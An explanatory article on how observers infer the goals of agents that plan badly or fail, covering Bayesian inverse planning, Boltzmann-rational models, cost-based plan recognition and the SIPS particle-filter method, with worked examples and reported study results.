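# How observers infer the goals of agents who plan badly or fail

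## What does it mean to infer a goal from bad planning?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to bring about by watching what it does. The agent and the observer can each be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists study goal inference as part of theory of mind, the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Computer scientists study it under names such as plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning (learning what an agent values from how it behaves). Most mathematical models in both fields assume that the agent plans well, or nearly so. Real agents forget things, look only a step or two ahead and take routes that lead nowhere, but observers can often still tell what they were trying to do.

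### Goals, plans, actions and outcomes

Suppose a woman leaves her house and walks towards the bus stop. Partway there she stops, feels in her bag, goes back to the house, comes out with her keys and sets off again. Her goal, the state of the world she is trying to bring about, is to be on the bus. Her plan is the sequence of actions she intends, and her first plan was faulty because it left out the keys. Her actions are the movements an onlooker can see. The outcome is what results, which depends partly on things she can't control, such as whether the bus runs late.

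An observer sees an agent's actions and perhaps their outcome, but never the goal or the plan. If a woman walks home as part of a plan to catch a bus and then misses it, catching the bus was still her goal. A passer-by who saw only the walk home would correctly conclude that she was going home, but would mistake that for the purpose of her plan.

Behaviour can fall short in several ways, and each leaves the observer with different evidence:

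- In an inefficient success, the agent reaches the goal at more cost than necessary, for instance by taking the long way round to the stop. The outcome gives the goal away and only the route needs explaining.
- With an unfinished action, the agent stops, or the observer has to judge, before there is any outcome.
- A reversible error takes the agent away from the goal but leaves it within reach. The forgotten keys are an example.
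- An irreversible failure puts the goal out of reach. The woman spends her last coins on a coffee and cannot pay the fare.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built puzzle versions of the last two. An agent moves around a grid of locked doors, keys and coloured gems. In one puzzle it heads for the blue gem and has to double back for a key to the second door. In the other it uses up its first key to get closer to the gem when it needed to collect two more keys first, and it never reaches the gem. An observer can then learn little about the goal from the agent's final position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that one method, plan recognition as planning, assumes that goals are always achievable, so it cannot infer a likely goal once the agent has made its goal unreachable.

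### Inverse planning

In inverse planning, the observer asks which goal would have led a planner to act as the agent did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this task with vision. Graphics software turns a scene into an image, and a viewer has to recover the scene from the image. Likewise, a planner turns a goal into actions, and the observer has to infer the goal from those actions. This is harder than planning because many goals can produce the same few steps. The observer therefore needs prior knowledge, and the result is a probability for each possible goal.

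The calculation needs two inputs. The prior, $P(g)$, is the probability that the observer gives to each goal $g$ before seeing the agent move. It may reflect the agent's habits or the layout of the place. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, goals that take less effort to reach have a higher prior. The likelihood, $P(a \mid g)$, is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would have taken the observed actions $a$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

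$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the actions. Every term also depends on the surroundings (walls, streets, doors), which the formula leaves out for brevity.

Suppose the woman has two possible goals, the bus stop and a café. Her town has a square grid of streets, with the bus stop two blocks east of her door and the café one block east and one block north. The observer knows that she takes the bus on six mornings in ten and goes to the café on the other four. Assume for now that she is perfectly efficient, so she always takes a shortest route and tosses a coin when two are equally short.

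She walks one block east. Someone going to the bus stop would certainly do that, so the likelihood is 1. Someone going to the café could just as well have started north, so the likelihood is 0.5. The posterior probability of the bus is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6}{1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.75$$

A second block east would settle the question, because no shortest route to the café goes that way. But suppose she turns back at the corner to fetch her keys. A perfectly efficient agent would not do this for either goal, so both likelihoods are zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and the posterior is undefined. To avoid this, the likelihood has to assign some probability to errors.

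### The Boltzmann-rational agent

Researchers usually allow for mistakes by assuming that agents choose the better action most of the time. To measure how much better one action is than another, they use the Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choice. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the corner where the woman is standing, and an action is a move she can make from there. Each action brings a reward, which can be negative. Here, each block she walks subtracts one unit until she arrives. The value of an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and acts as well as possible afterwards, so a step in the wrong direction has a low value even if the step itself subtracts little. Baker and colleagues give golf as another example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, the action is a choice of club and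 shot, and each stroke subtracts one.

A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the value of every action and picks better ones exponentially more often. If $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for an agent with goal $g$, then

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The parameter β (beta) sets the amount of noise in the agent's choices. At zero the agent chooses completely at random, and as β grows towards infinity it becomes the perfectly efficient walker, who always takes the best action.

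If the woman at the first corner wants to reach the bus, going east has a value of −1, because the stop is one block away. North, south and west each have a value of −3, because she would waste one block and then walk two more to reach the stop. With β at 1, she goes east with probability 0.71 and takes each of the other streets with probability 0.10. With β at 2, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02.

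The observer's conclusions also become more cautious. With β at 1, her first block east raises the probability that she wants the bus from 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.75 under the efficient model. The calculation no longer fails when she turns back for the keys. Turning back has a probability of 0.10 whether she wants the bus or the café, so the observer's estimate stays at 0.71. The observer treats the walk home as a random error, whereas a neighbour at the window would probably guess that she had forgotten something.

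*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice. It has lasted for good reasons. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note that a single parameter covers the whole range from random to optimal choice, and that the formula can be justified as the distribution that assumes least beyond what the observed behaviour requires. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high was especially harmful to the inference. An observer who overestimates how careful an agent is will read too much into her mistakes. The model also suits errors that follow no pattern, which limits its use because many human errors are systematic.

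### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues ran one of the first studies to compare a computational model of goal inference with adults' judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology subject pool watched a small circle move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The researchers told them that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, A, B or C. A and B were in the right-hand corners, and the position of C varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap that the alien could pass through. Each of the 99 clips paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

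When an alien was going around a solid wall, its path didn't indicate whether it wanted A or B. If the wall had a gap, the same path was evidence against B, because an alien heading for B could have gone straight through. Participants rated B lower in that case, so they were taking into account a route the alien had not used.

The study compared four possible accounts of what observers assume, the first three of them with a Boltzmann-rational planner inside:

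- **Single goal:** the agent pursues one goal throughout, and any detour is noise.
- **Changing goal:** the agent may switch to another goal after any step.
- **Subgoal:** the agent may have one stop to make on the way.
- **Last move:** the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards, and the earlier path does not count.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw longer paths and judged in hindsight which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four journeys by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average ratings, after correcting for the extra flexibility of the more complex models.

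| Account | Goal, judged during the path | Goal, judged in hindsight | Prediction of a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These fits are very close, but the 0.97 in the first column is less impressive given that a rule that ignores nearly everything the alien did scores 0.96. The accounts agree on most clips. They differ on clips with a gap in the wall, at moments when the latest steps could lead to either A or B. If the alien had gone round the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the last-move rule made them about equally likely. So people did use the whole path, but the evidence for this comes from a fairly small group of trials. The third experiment is stronger evidence, since only the subgoal account came close to the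 participants' predictions.

In the first experiment, the single-goal account matched people's judgments best with β at 0.5, which assumes a very erratic agent. The changing-goal account did best with β at 2, which assumes less randomness. An observer who assumes one fixed goal has to explain a detour as noise, but one who allows goals to change can explain it as a change of mind. How much randomness an observer needs to assume therefore depends on what other explanations are available.

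Baker and colleagues did not include bad planning among the explanations they considered. Their paper opens with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way, and they suggest that she is acting erratically, has changed her mind or has just finished an errand. These readings match the single-goal, changing-goal and subgoal accounts, respectively. None of the three fits well if she turned back because she had forgotten her keys. The aliens in the study's mazes also had little opportunity to fail, since there were no locked doors and no keys to waste. The researchers suggested that people may move around a flat space almost optimally and expect others to do the same. They left open whether the results would hold outside the laboratory.

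Later work extended the approach but still assumed that agents plan near-optimally. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), added beliefs, desires, and social goals such as chasing and fleeing. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) replaced the moving dots with jointed bodies that stack blocks and cross obstacle courses. In their model, the probability of a plan still falls exponentially with the energy its movements use.

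### Bounded rationality

The economist Herbert Simon took a different view of error. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that economic theory assumed a skill in computation that nobody had shown people to have when making complex choices. He wanted a kind of rationality that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. One simplification he proposed was to stop searching once a result is satisfactory. For example, a homeowner might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take an offer that meets it. In another example, from chess, Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but found that a player searching for clearly winning positions could get by with examining fewer than 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced that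 term in 1957, and it now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) includes a proof that can be used to argue that the Boltzmann formula already covers Simon's idea, though the proof concerns only how good an agent's choices are. It assumes only that the choices are satisfactory on average, falling short of the best by some set amount. The Boltzmann formula follows, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. Simon was also interested in how people arrive at their choices. A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the true value of every move and sometimes fails to act on it, but a chess player who looks at 100 lines out of 10²⁴ never finds out what most moves are worth, and may play a losing move after careful thought.

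The gem puzzles depend on the same distinction between noisily rational actors and boundedly rational planners. A boundedly rational planner tries to plan well but has limited computation, memory or attention. The woman without her keys is closer to this kind of planner, because she meant to take every step towards the bus stop but her plan was faulty. An observer can keep the prior and Bayes' rule for agents like her, but the likelihood contains the assumptions about planning, so it needs a different model in place of the near-optimal planner.

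## Why does treating mistakes as random noise mislead the observer?

A Boltzmann-rational agent finishes planning, correctly, before it acts, so it can go wrong only in choosing its actions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses for comparison a version that works out the expected future reward of every state in advance and then chooses noisily among its actions. Every mistake in this model is a slip, an action that the plan did not call for. The model cannot represent a planning mistake, in which the agent does exactly what it intended but the plan doesn't serve the goal.

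### Rare and unconnected errors

The formula makes large errors very rare. With β at 1, a wrong turn that wastes ten blocks is about 3,000 times less likely than a wrong turn at the same corner that wastes two. That is reasonable for someone who knows how many blocks each turn will waste, but someone who has not looked far enough ahead may take the ten-block detour as readily as the two-block one.

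The model also treats errors as independent of one another. Suppose the woman on her way to the bus walks four blocks west when the stop is due east. With β at 1, the model gives each block a probability of about 0.10 and multiplies the four together, so the whole walk has a probability of about 1 in 12,000. But if she misremembered where the stop was, she made a single mistake and then walked four blocks as she intended.

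Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, express the independence as an equation:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{history}) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability of the agent's next action $a$, given its current state $s$ and everything it has done so far. On the right, π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the goal is fixed, the agent's past actions don't affect the prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the shortest. Even after the commuter takes route A four days in a row, the model predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence.

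Treating mistakes as independent also affects which goal the observer infers. In one of the gem puzzles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, the agent doubles back to fetch a key that it needs for the blue gem. A Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent turned back, because random noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps.

### The last key

The next example uses invented numbers. An agent wants a red, a blue or a yellow gem, and the observer considers the three equally likely. The blue and yellow gems are in the open, but the red gem is behind two locked doors in a row. Each key works only once, and the agent has one left. It could use that key to open a storeroom that holds two more, enough for both doors. Instead it uses the key on the first door and can never reach the red gem.

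An agent that wants the blue or yellow gem has no need to open this door, but loses little by doing so. Give that a likelihood of 0.1. A fully informed agent that wants the red gem would be ruining its own chances, so give that a likelihood of 0.01. The priors are equal and cancel out:

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{door}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 0.05$$

The observer concludes that the agent almost certainly doesn't want the gem it has just moved towards.

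Now suppose that an agent that wants the red gem plans too shallowly with probability 0.7. It looks no further than the first door, and then opens it with probability 0.9. The rest of the time it is fully informed, as before. The likelihood for red becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.633$$

Shallow planning gives the other agents no new reason to open the door, so their likelihoods stay at 0.1. The posterior for red is 0.633 divided by 0.833, or about 76%. This figure depends on the invented numbers, but red rises above its prior of one third as long as more than about one agent in ten plans shallowly.

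Adding noise to the first model cannot produce this result. Suppose the agent has four possible actions and picks one at random half the time. The likelihoods become 0.13 for red and 0.175 for each of the others, which raises the probability of red from 5% to 27%. If the agent always picks at random, or if β is zero, all three likelihoods are 0.25 and red returns to one third. Red can't go higher than that, and it gets there only if the observer ignores what the agent did. Noise brings the likelihoods closer together, but it can't reverse their order as long as opening the door is a worse move for an agent that wants red.

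Alanqary and colleagues tested a Boltzmann model on a puzzle of this kind. When the agent unlocked the first door, the model's probability for the red gem fell and its probability for the yellow gem rose the most, but people watching the same agent recognised that it wanted the red gem.

### Comparing the costs of plans

Work on plan recognition ran into a similar problem. Earlier programs usually relied on a hand-made library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, instead used a planner, software that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. Their method keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order. In one example, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes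 the observed moves, so the method rules out the other two words.

With this method, one wasted step can eliminate every goal. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the all-or-nothing test with a comparison of two costs. For each goal $G$, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$ and the cheapest plan that does not. If $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

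$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \Delta)}$$

In one example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid takes a roundabout path towards one of six places. The path fits no optimal plan for reaching any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. After six steps, following the observed path adds 3.17 to the cost of reaching place A, but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching place C. With β at 1, the likelihood of the observed path is 0.04 if the goal is A and 0.30 if it is C, so the path favours C over A.

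This method can account for a detour, which still leads to the goal, but not for a dead end. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent pursuing a goal follows some plan that achieves it, and they give every other sequence of actions a probability of zero. No plan for the red gem can include putting the last key in the first door. Once the agent does this, the cost of complying with the observed actions is infinite and the likelihood is zero, whatever the value of β, whereas the Boltzmann calculation left red with a probability of 5%.

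### Agents that wander

Masters and Sardina (2019) showed in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that cost comparison can also go wrong while every goal is still within reach. They considered an agent that sets off efficiently towards the first of three goals, then starts walking in loops partway there. A loop wastes the same effort whichever goal the agent has, so it gives the observer no reason to favour any of them. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, however, each loop raises the probability of the first goal.

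The 1 in the denominator causes this. When the cost differences are small, the 1 makes up much of the denominator and keeps the goals' likelihoods fairly close together. As the waste builds up, the exponential terms grow and the 1 becomes negligible. All the likelihoods fall, but the ratios between them widen, and only the ratios matter once the observer rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

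Masters and Sardina removed the 1, so that the likelihood is simply proportional to $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$. Looping then has no effect, because the wasted cost is the same for every goal and cancels out. This fits their earlier paper on path planning, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, which gave a formula that needs only the agent's starting point and current location.

They also wanted the observer to lose confidence when an agent behaves erratically, so they made β depend on the agent's efficiency. For each goal, they divide the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions. They take the highest of these ratios, which is 1 if the agent has been perfectly efficient for at least one goal, and raise it to a chosen power to get β. The table shows the probability of the first goal in the looping example, with β fixed at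 0.1 for the original formula and a power of 2 for the new one.

| Agent's position | Ramírez and Geffner's formula | Masters and Sardina's formula |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival at the point | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| After one loop | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| After two loops | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| After ten loops | 0.48 | 0.34 |

This suits the agents Masters and Sardina had in mind, who might be drunk, deliberately deceptive or working with costs the observer doesn't know about, but it helps less with an agent that plans badly. They proved that their formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the original. If the original puts a wrong goal first, their formula can make the observer less sure of that goal but can't move the right one above it. The red gem, for example, still has an infinite cost and a likelihood of zero.

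Inefficient behaviour can also help reveal an agent's goal. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer when the movements were optimal. An observer who trusts the evidence less whenever an agent is inefficient would lose some of that information.

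### Similar routes

Other researchers kept the idea of noisy choice and changed what the agent is choosing between. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, started from a problem with counting options. If a person can go left or right around an obstacle and both routes are equally good, the Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right that are almost the same as the existing one lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person's situation has hardly changed.

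Their model, LESS, divides each route's weight by its similarity to all the available routes. For a finite set of routes, the probability of route $r$ is

$$P(r) \propto \frac{\exp(R(r))}{\sum_{r'} s(r, r')}$$

where $R$ is the reward for a route and $s$ measures how similar two routes are. Three identical routes on the right then share the weight of one.

Bobu and colleagues compared LESS with the Boltzmann formula in a study of 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left route and a right route, and 47.5% went left. Another group chose between the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. LESS was closer, but the second group had only 37 people and the task was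 very simple.

The same flaw distorts inference. The Boltzmann formula gives a low probability to a route with many near-copies, so the observer learns too little from seeing the agent take it, and too much from a route with few. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model from single demonstrations, but less consistent results when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. Ramírez and Geffner's formula has the opposite fault, because it compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half when it should be one quarter.

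### Consistent habits

Laidlaw and Dragan addressed the problem of the commuter who keeps taking route A. In their model, the agent makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then sticks to it:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the agent's expected total reward from following policy π. Better policies are still exponentially more likely, but the observer can now use each action to help predict the next. After the agent takes route A for four days, the model predicts route A again.

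They tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The task was to predict a player's next action from the player's earlier actions. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, even though it learned from less than three minutes of play. This is strong evidence that people's deviations are consistent, but less direct evidence about inferring goals, because the researchers gave the model the players' reward function and left inferring unknown rewards to later work.

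Neither repair would lead the observer to infer that the agent wants the red gem. LESS still assumes that people know how good each route is, and changes only how the alternatives count against one another. In Laidlaw and Dragan's model, a policy that wastes the last key starts with a low probability because it earns little for an agent that wants red. The agent also uses its last key only once, so the observer can't learn a habit from it. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, so an agent can be more careful in some places than in others. But assuming extra carelessness at the locked door would raise the probability that the agent wants red to one third at most.

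*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a separate policy for each possible goal from examples of agents pursuing it, including their bad habits, instead of assuming noise around an optimal plan. One test added needless turns to an agent's path through a small grid with six possible goals. After seeing the first 30% of the path, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for a method that had learned optimal behaviour. GRAIL had learned from seven example paths for each goal, all with the same kind of error, but an observer watching a stranger make a mistake for the first time has no such examples.

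### Where random noise is good enough

Many errors set the agent back by about the same amount whatever its goal is. They lower the likelihood of its behavior under every goal by a similar factor, which cancels out in Bayes' rule, so it hardly matters how the observer explains them. The noise model misleads the observer mainly when an error sets the agent back much more under its real goal than under the alternatives, as with the last key.

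Brief errors rarely have that effect. In a second experiment by Alanqary and colleagues, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell words, and the Boltzmann model's inferences closely matched people's even when the agents had planned badly. The researchers suggest this was because the agents could undo their mistakes in only one or two actions. Ramírez and Geffner tested their 2010 method on inefficient plans for activities on a campus and in a kitchen. With an optimal planner, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in at least 88% of the problems, even when only a tenth of the actions were visible. These tests were easy, though, with only two possible goals on the campus and three in the kitchen.

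The simple model also needs no recordings of human behaviour when the observer moves to a new setting, but its computing time depends on the size of the problem. For a taxi puzzle with 125 states, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Boltzmann program took about two seconds to prepare and then processed each observation almost instantly. For the gem puzzles, which have around 100,000 states, preparation took 55 minutes, and the program still could not distinguish between the three gems as possible goals. It had to work out the best action throughout the puzzle for every possible goal before the agent moved, including in places that an agent planning only a few steps ahead would never consider.

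## How can an observer infer a goal while a limited planner is still acting?

An observer can avoid most of this preparation by planning only about as far ahead as the agent does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the gem puzzles to test such a method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS models the agent as searching a little, acting, and then searching again. The observer keeps a small set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extending them as the agent moves and dropping those that no longer fit its actions.

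### An agent that searches a little at a time

Before it acts, the agent explores possible future states one by one. Its search budget, written η (eta), is the number of states it explores before it stops. The model draws a new budget each time the agent plans, using a negative binomial distribution:

$$P(\eta = n) = \binom{n+r-1}{n}\, q^{n}\,(1-q)^{r}$$

At each point, the agent either explores another state, with probability $q$, or loses patience. It stops searching once it has lost patience $r$ times, and the number of states it can explore before then is its budget. In most of their tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set $r$ to 2 and $q$ to 0.95. The average budget is then 38 states, and the most likely budgets are 18 and 19. About 4% of budgets are five states or fewer, and about 3% are over 100. The researchers reasoned that very long plans take too much thought and very short ones don't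 help much.

The agent explores using a version of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. For each state $s$ within reach, A* adds the cost of getting there, $c(s)$, to a heuristic $h(s,g)$, which is a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal:

$$f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest total next. The agent in SIPS chooses at random, but strongly favours low totals:

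$$P_{\text{expand}}(s) \propto \exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$$

The formula resembles the Boltzmann one, but the noise affects which possibilities the agent considers, not which moves it makes. The parameter γ (gamma) sets the amount of noise. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state whose total is one step higher than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be considered next. The search is therefore quite orderly, and most of the agent's mistakes come from its small budget and its rough heuristic.

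When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it chose. It follows this partial plan exactly and searches again only when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The model therefore doesn't include slips, where an agent departs from its plan by mistake. Alanqary and colleagues later added slips and goal confusion.

An agent like this can easily waste its last key. In one of the puzzles, the heuristic counts the steps to the gem as if there were no doors, so the square behind the first door looks promising because it is closer to the gem. If the search stops there, the agent plans to use the key on that door. Only a longer search would have shown that it needed more keys.

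### An observer with a set of guesses

To find the probability of each goal $g$, the observer has to consider every plan that the agent might have had along the way:

$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{s,\,p,\,a}\ \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\; P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)\; P(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, a_\tau)\; P(o_{\tau+1} \mid s_{\tau+1})$$

The four factors give the probabilities of the agent's plan $p$, its action $a$, the resulting state $s$ and the observer's observation $o$. The last factor allows for small errors in what the observer sees. Without it, a guess that put the agent one square away from its real position would have a likelihood of zero.

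There are far too many plans to add up, so SIPS uses a particle filter, which approximates the sum with a limited number of weighted guesses, or particles. Each particle holds a goal, a plan and the position that the plan has brought the agent to. The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. For each new observation, the program does the following:

1. It moves every particle forward one step. If a particle's plan has run out, the program draws a new budget and searches again for that particle. Otherwise it just reads off the next action.
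2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where that particle's plan has put the agent.
3. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, it draws a new set before the next observation, copying particles in proportion to their weights.
4. After drawing a new set, it tries to change some of the particles, because many of them are now identical.

In the last step, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call rejuvenation, the program uses two kinds of move. In a goal move, it proposes a different goal for the particle, usually one close to the agent's current position, and simulates the particle's history again from the start. This can bring back a goal that the program dropped too early. In a replanning move, it keeps the goal, goes back to about the time when the particle's plan and the agent's behaviour diverged, and searches again from there. The program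 accepts or rejects each change using the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which compares how well the old and new versions fit the observations and corrects for how likely the program was to propose each one.

### Six particles in a corridor

The following example uses invented numbers. A corridor has seven squares, numbered from west to east. A key is on square 1, a blue gem on square 5, a locked door on square 6 and a red gem on square 7. The agent starts on square 3 and wants the red gem. It walks east to square 4, then turns around and walks west to square 2.

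The observer starts with three particles for each gem, all with a weight of 1. A particle keeps its weight if its plan puts the agent on the correct square; otherwise its weight drops to a twentieth of what it was.

| Particle | Goal | First plan | Weight after the agent reaches square 4 | Weight after it returns to square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue | Walk to square 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B | Blue | Walk to square 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
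| C | Blue | Walk to square 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| D | Red | Walk to square 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Red | Walk to square 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| F | Red | Fetch the key from square 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The first observation puts the agent on square 4, and only F predicted a different square. F had a large planning budget, so its search got as far as the key and found the best plan for reaching the red gem, but the agent did not plan that well. The probability that the agent's goal is the red gem is now 41%.

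Particles C and D have reached the end of their plans, so the program searches again only for them. C's new plan is to walk to the blue gem on the next square. The program draws a larger budget for D, and the search finds the key to the locked door, so D's new plan is to walk west. The second observation shows the agent back on square 3, as only D predicted, and the probability of the red gem rises to 88%.

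D now holds most of the weight. The program draws a new set of particles when the effective sample size falls below a quarter of the number of particles, which is 1.5 for six particles. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1.4, so the program draws a new set. A typical draw gives five copies of D and one other particle, say A. A goal move could now switch A to the red gem. If E had survived instead, a replanning move could have returned it to square 4 and given it a second chance to find the key. In this example, A stays as it is.

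In the third observation, the agent is on square 2. All five copies of D match this position, but under A's plan the agent would be at the blue gem on square 5. The probability that the goal is the red gem is now 99%.

With only six particles, this result depends partly on luck. If D's first plan had also gone to square 5, no particle would have matched the agent's path when it turned back, and the observer would have had to rely on the rejuvenation moves.

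### Why turning back separates the models

A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 interprets the same three steps differently. On each square, walking the wrong way wastes two steps, so the observer expects an agent to take the better direction with probability 0.88. The step east is right for the blue gem and wrong for the red one, which lowers the probability of red to 12%. The first step west brings red back to 50%, and the second raises it to 88%, because this observer only counts the steps for and against red.

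A shallow planner that wanted the red gem would also step east, so SIPS treats that step as only weak evidence against red. When the agent turns back, SIPS explains all the steps that follow by a single event, in which one plan ends and another begins. The neighbour who guesses that the woman has forgotten her keys reasons in much the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two models with people's judgements in a pilot study. Participants watched an agent in ten gem puzzles and, every six steps, rated how likely each gem was to be the agent's goal. Four of the agent's paths were efficient, and the other six were clearly inefficient or ended in failure. The correlation with people's average ratings was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. In the puzzle where the agent doubles back for a key to reach the blue gem, the correlation was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the Boltzmann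 model.

In the puzzle where the agent wastes its key, SIPS ranked the blue gem first from step 19, when the agent turned towards the first door, and still did after the agent used the key at step 21. The Boltzmann model still ranked the red gem first. Once the blue gem was out of reach, a method based on Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison gave all three gems the same probability, including the red one, which it had already ruled out.

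The pilot had only eight participants according to the main text, or five according to the supplement, and the researchers chose the paths to show detours and failures. Some of the Boltzmann model's errors also had nothing to do with action noise. This version discounted future rewards by 10% per step, so a distant gem was worth very little and an agent's steps towards it looked almost random. The model therefore favoured the red gem early on without good reason. A Boltzmann model that used plain walking distances would not have had this fault, so 0.51 probably understates how well action noise can match people.

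### Accuracy and speed

The researchers also tested SIPS in four domains, this time measuring how often it ranked the true goal first:

- In Taxi, a taxi has to take a passenger to one of three places on a grid.
- In Doors, Keys & Gems, the source of the gem puzzles, the agent wants one of three gems.
- In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.
- In Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten computer servers.

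They compared it with two versions of their Boltzmann program, a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The standard version estimated the value of actions by sampling states from the whole domain. The "oracle" version sampled only the states that appeared in the test paths. This isn't possible when watching a live agent, but it shows how well the method could do if it sampled only the relevant states. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three-quarters of the way through its path, followed by the average computing time per step.

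| Domain | SIPS | Standard version | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.2 s) | 0.86 (0.1 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.74 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7 s) |
| Block Words | 0.91 (4 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6 s) |

The standard version did better in Taxi, which is small enough for it to work out every value. In Doors, Keys & Gems and Intrusion Detection, it did no better than guessing. The computing times are only a rough guide because the programs used different languages and ran on different computers, but the number of states visited shows a similar gap. In the gem puzzles, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and the standard version visited 250,000.

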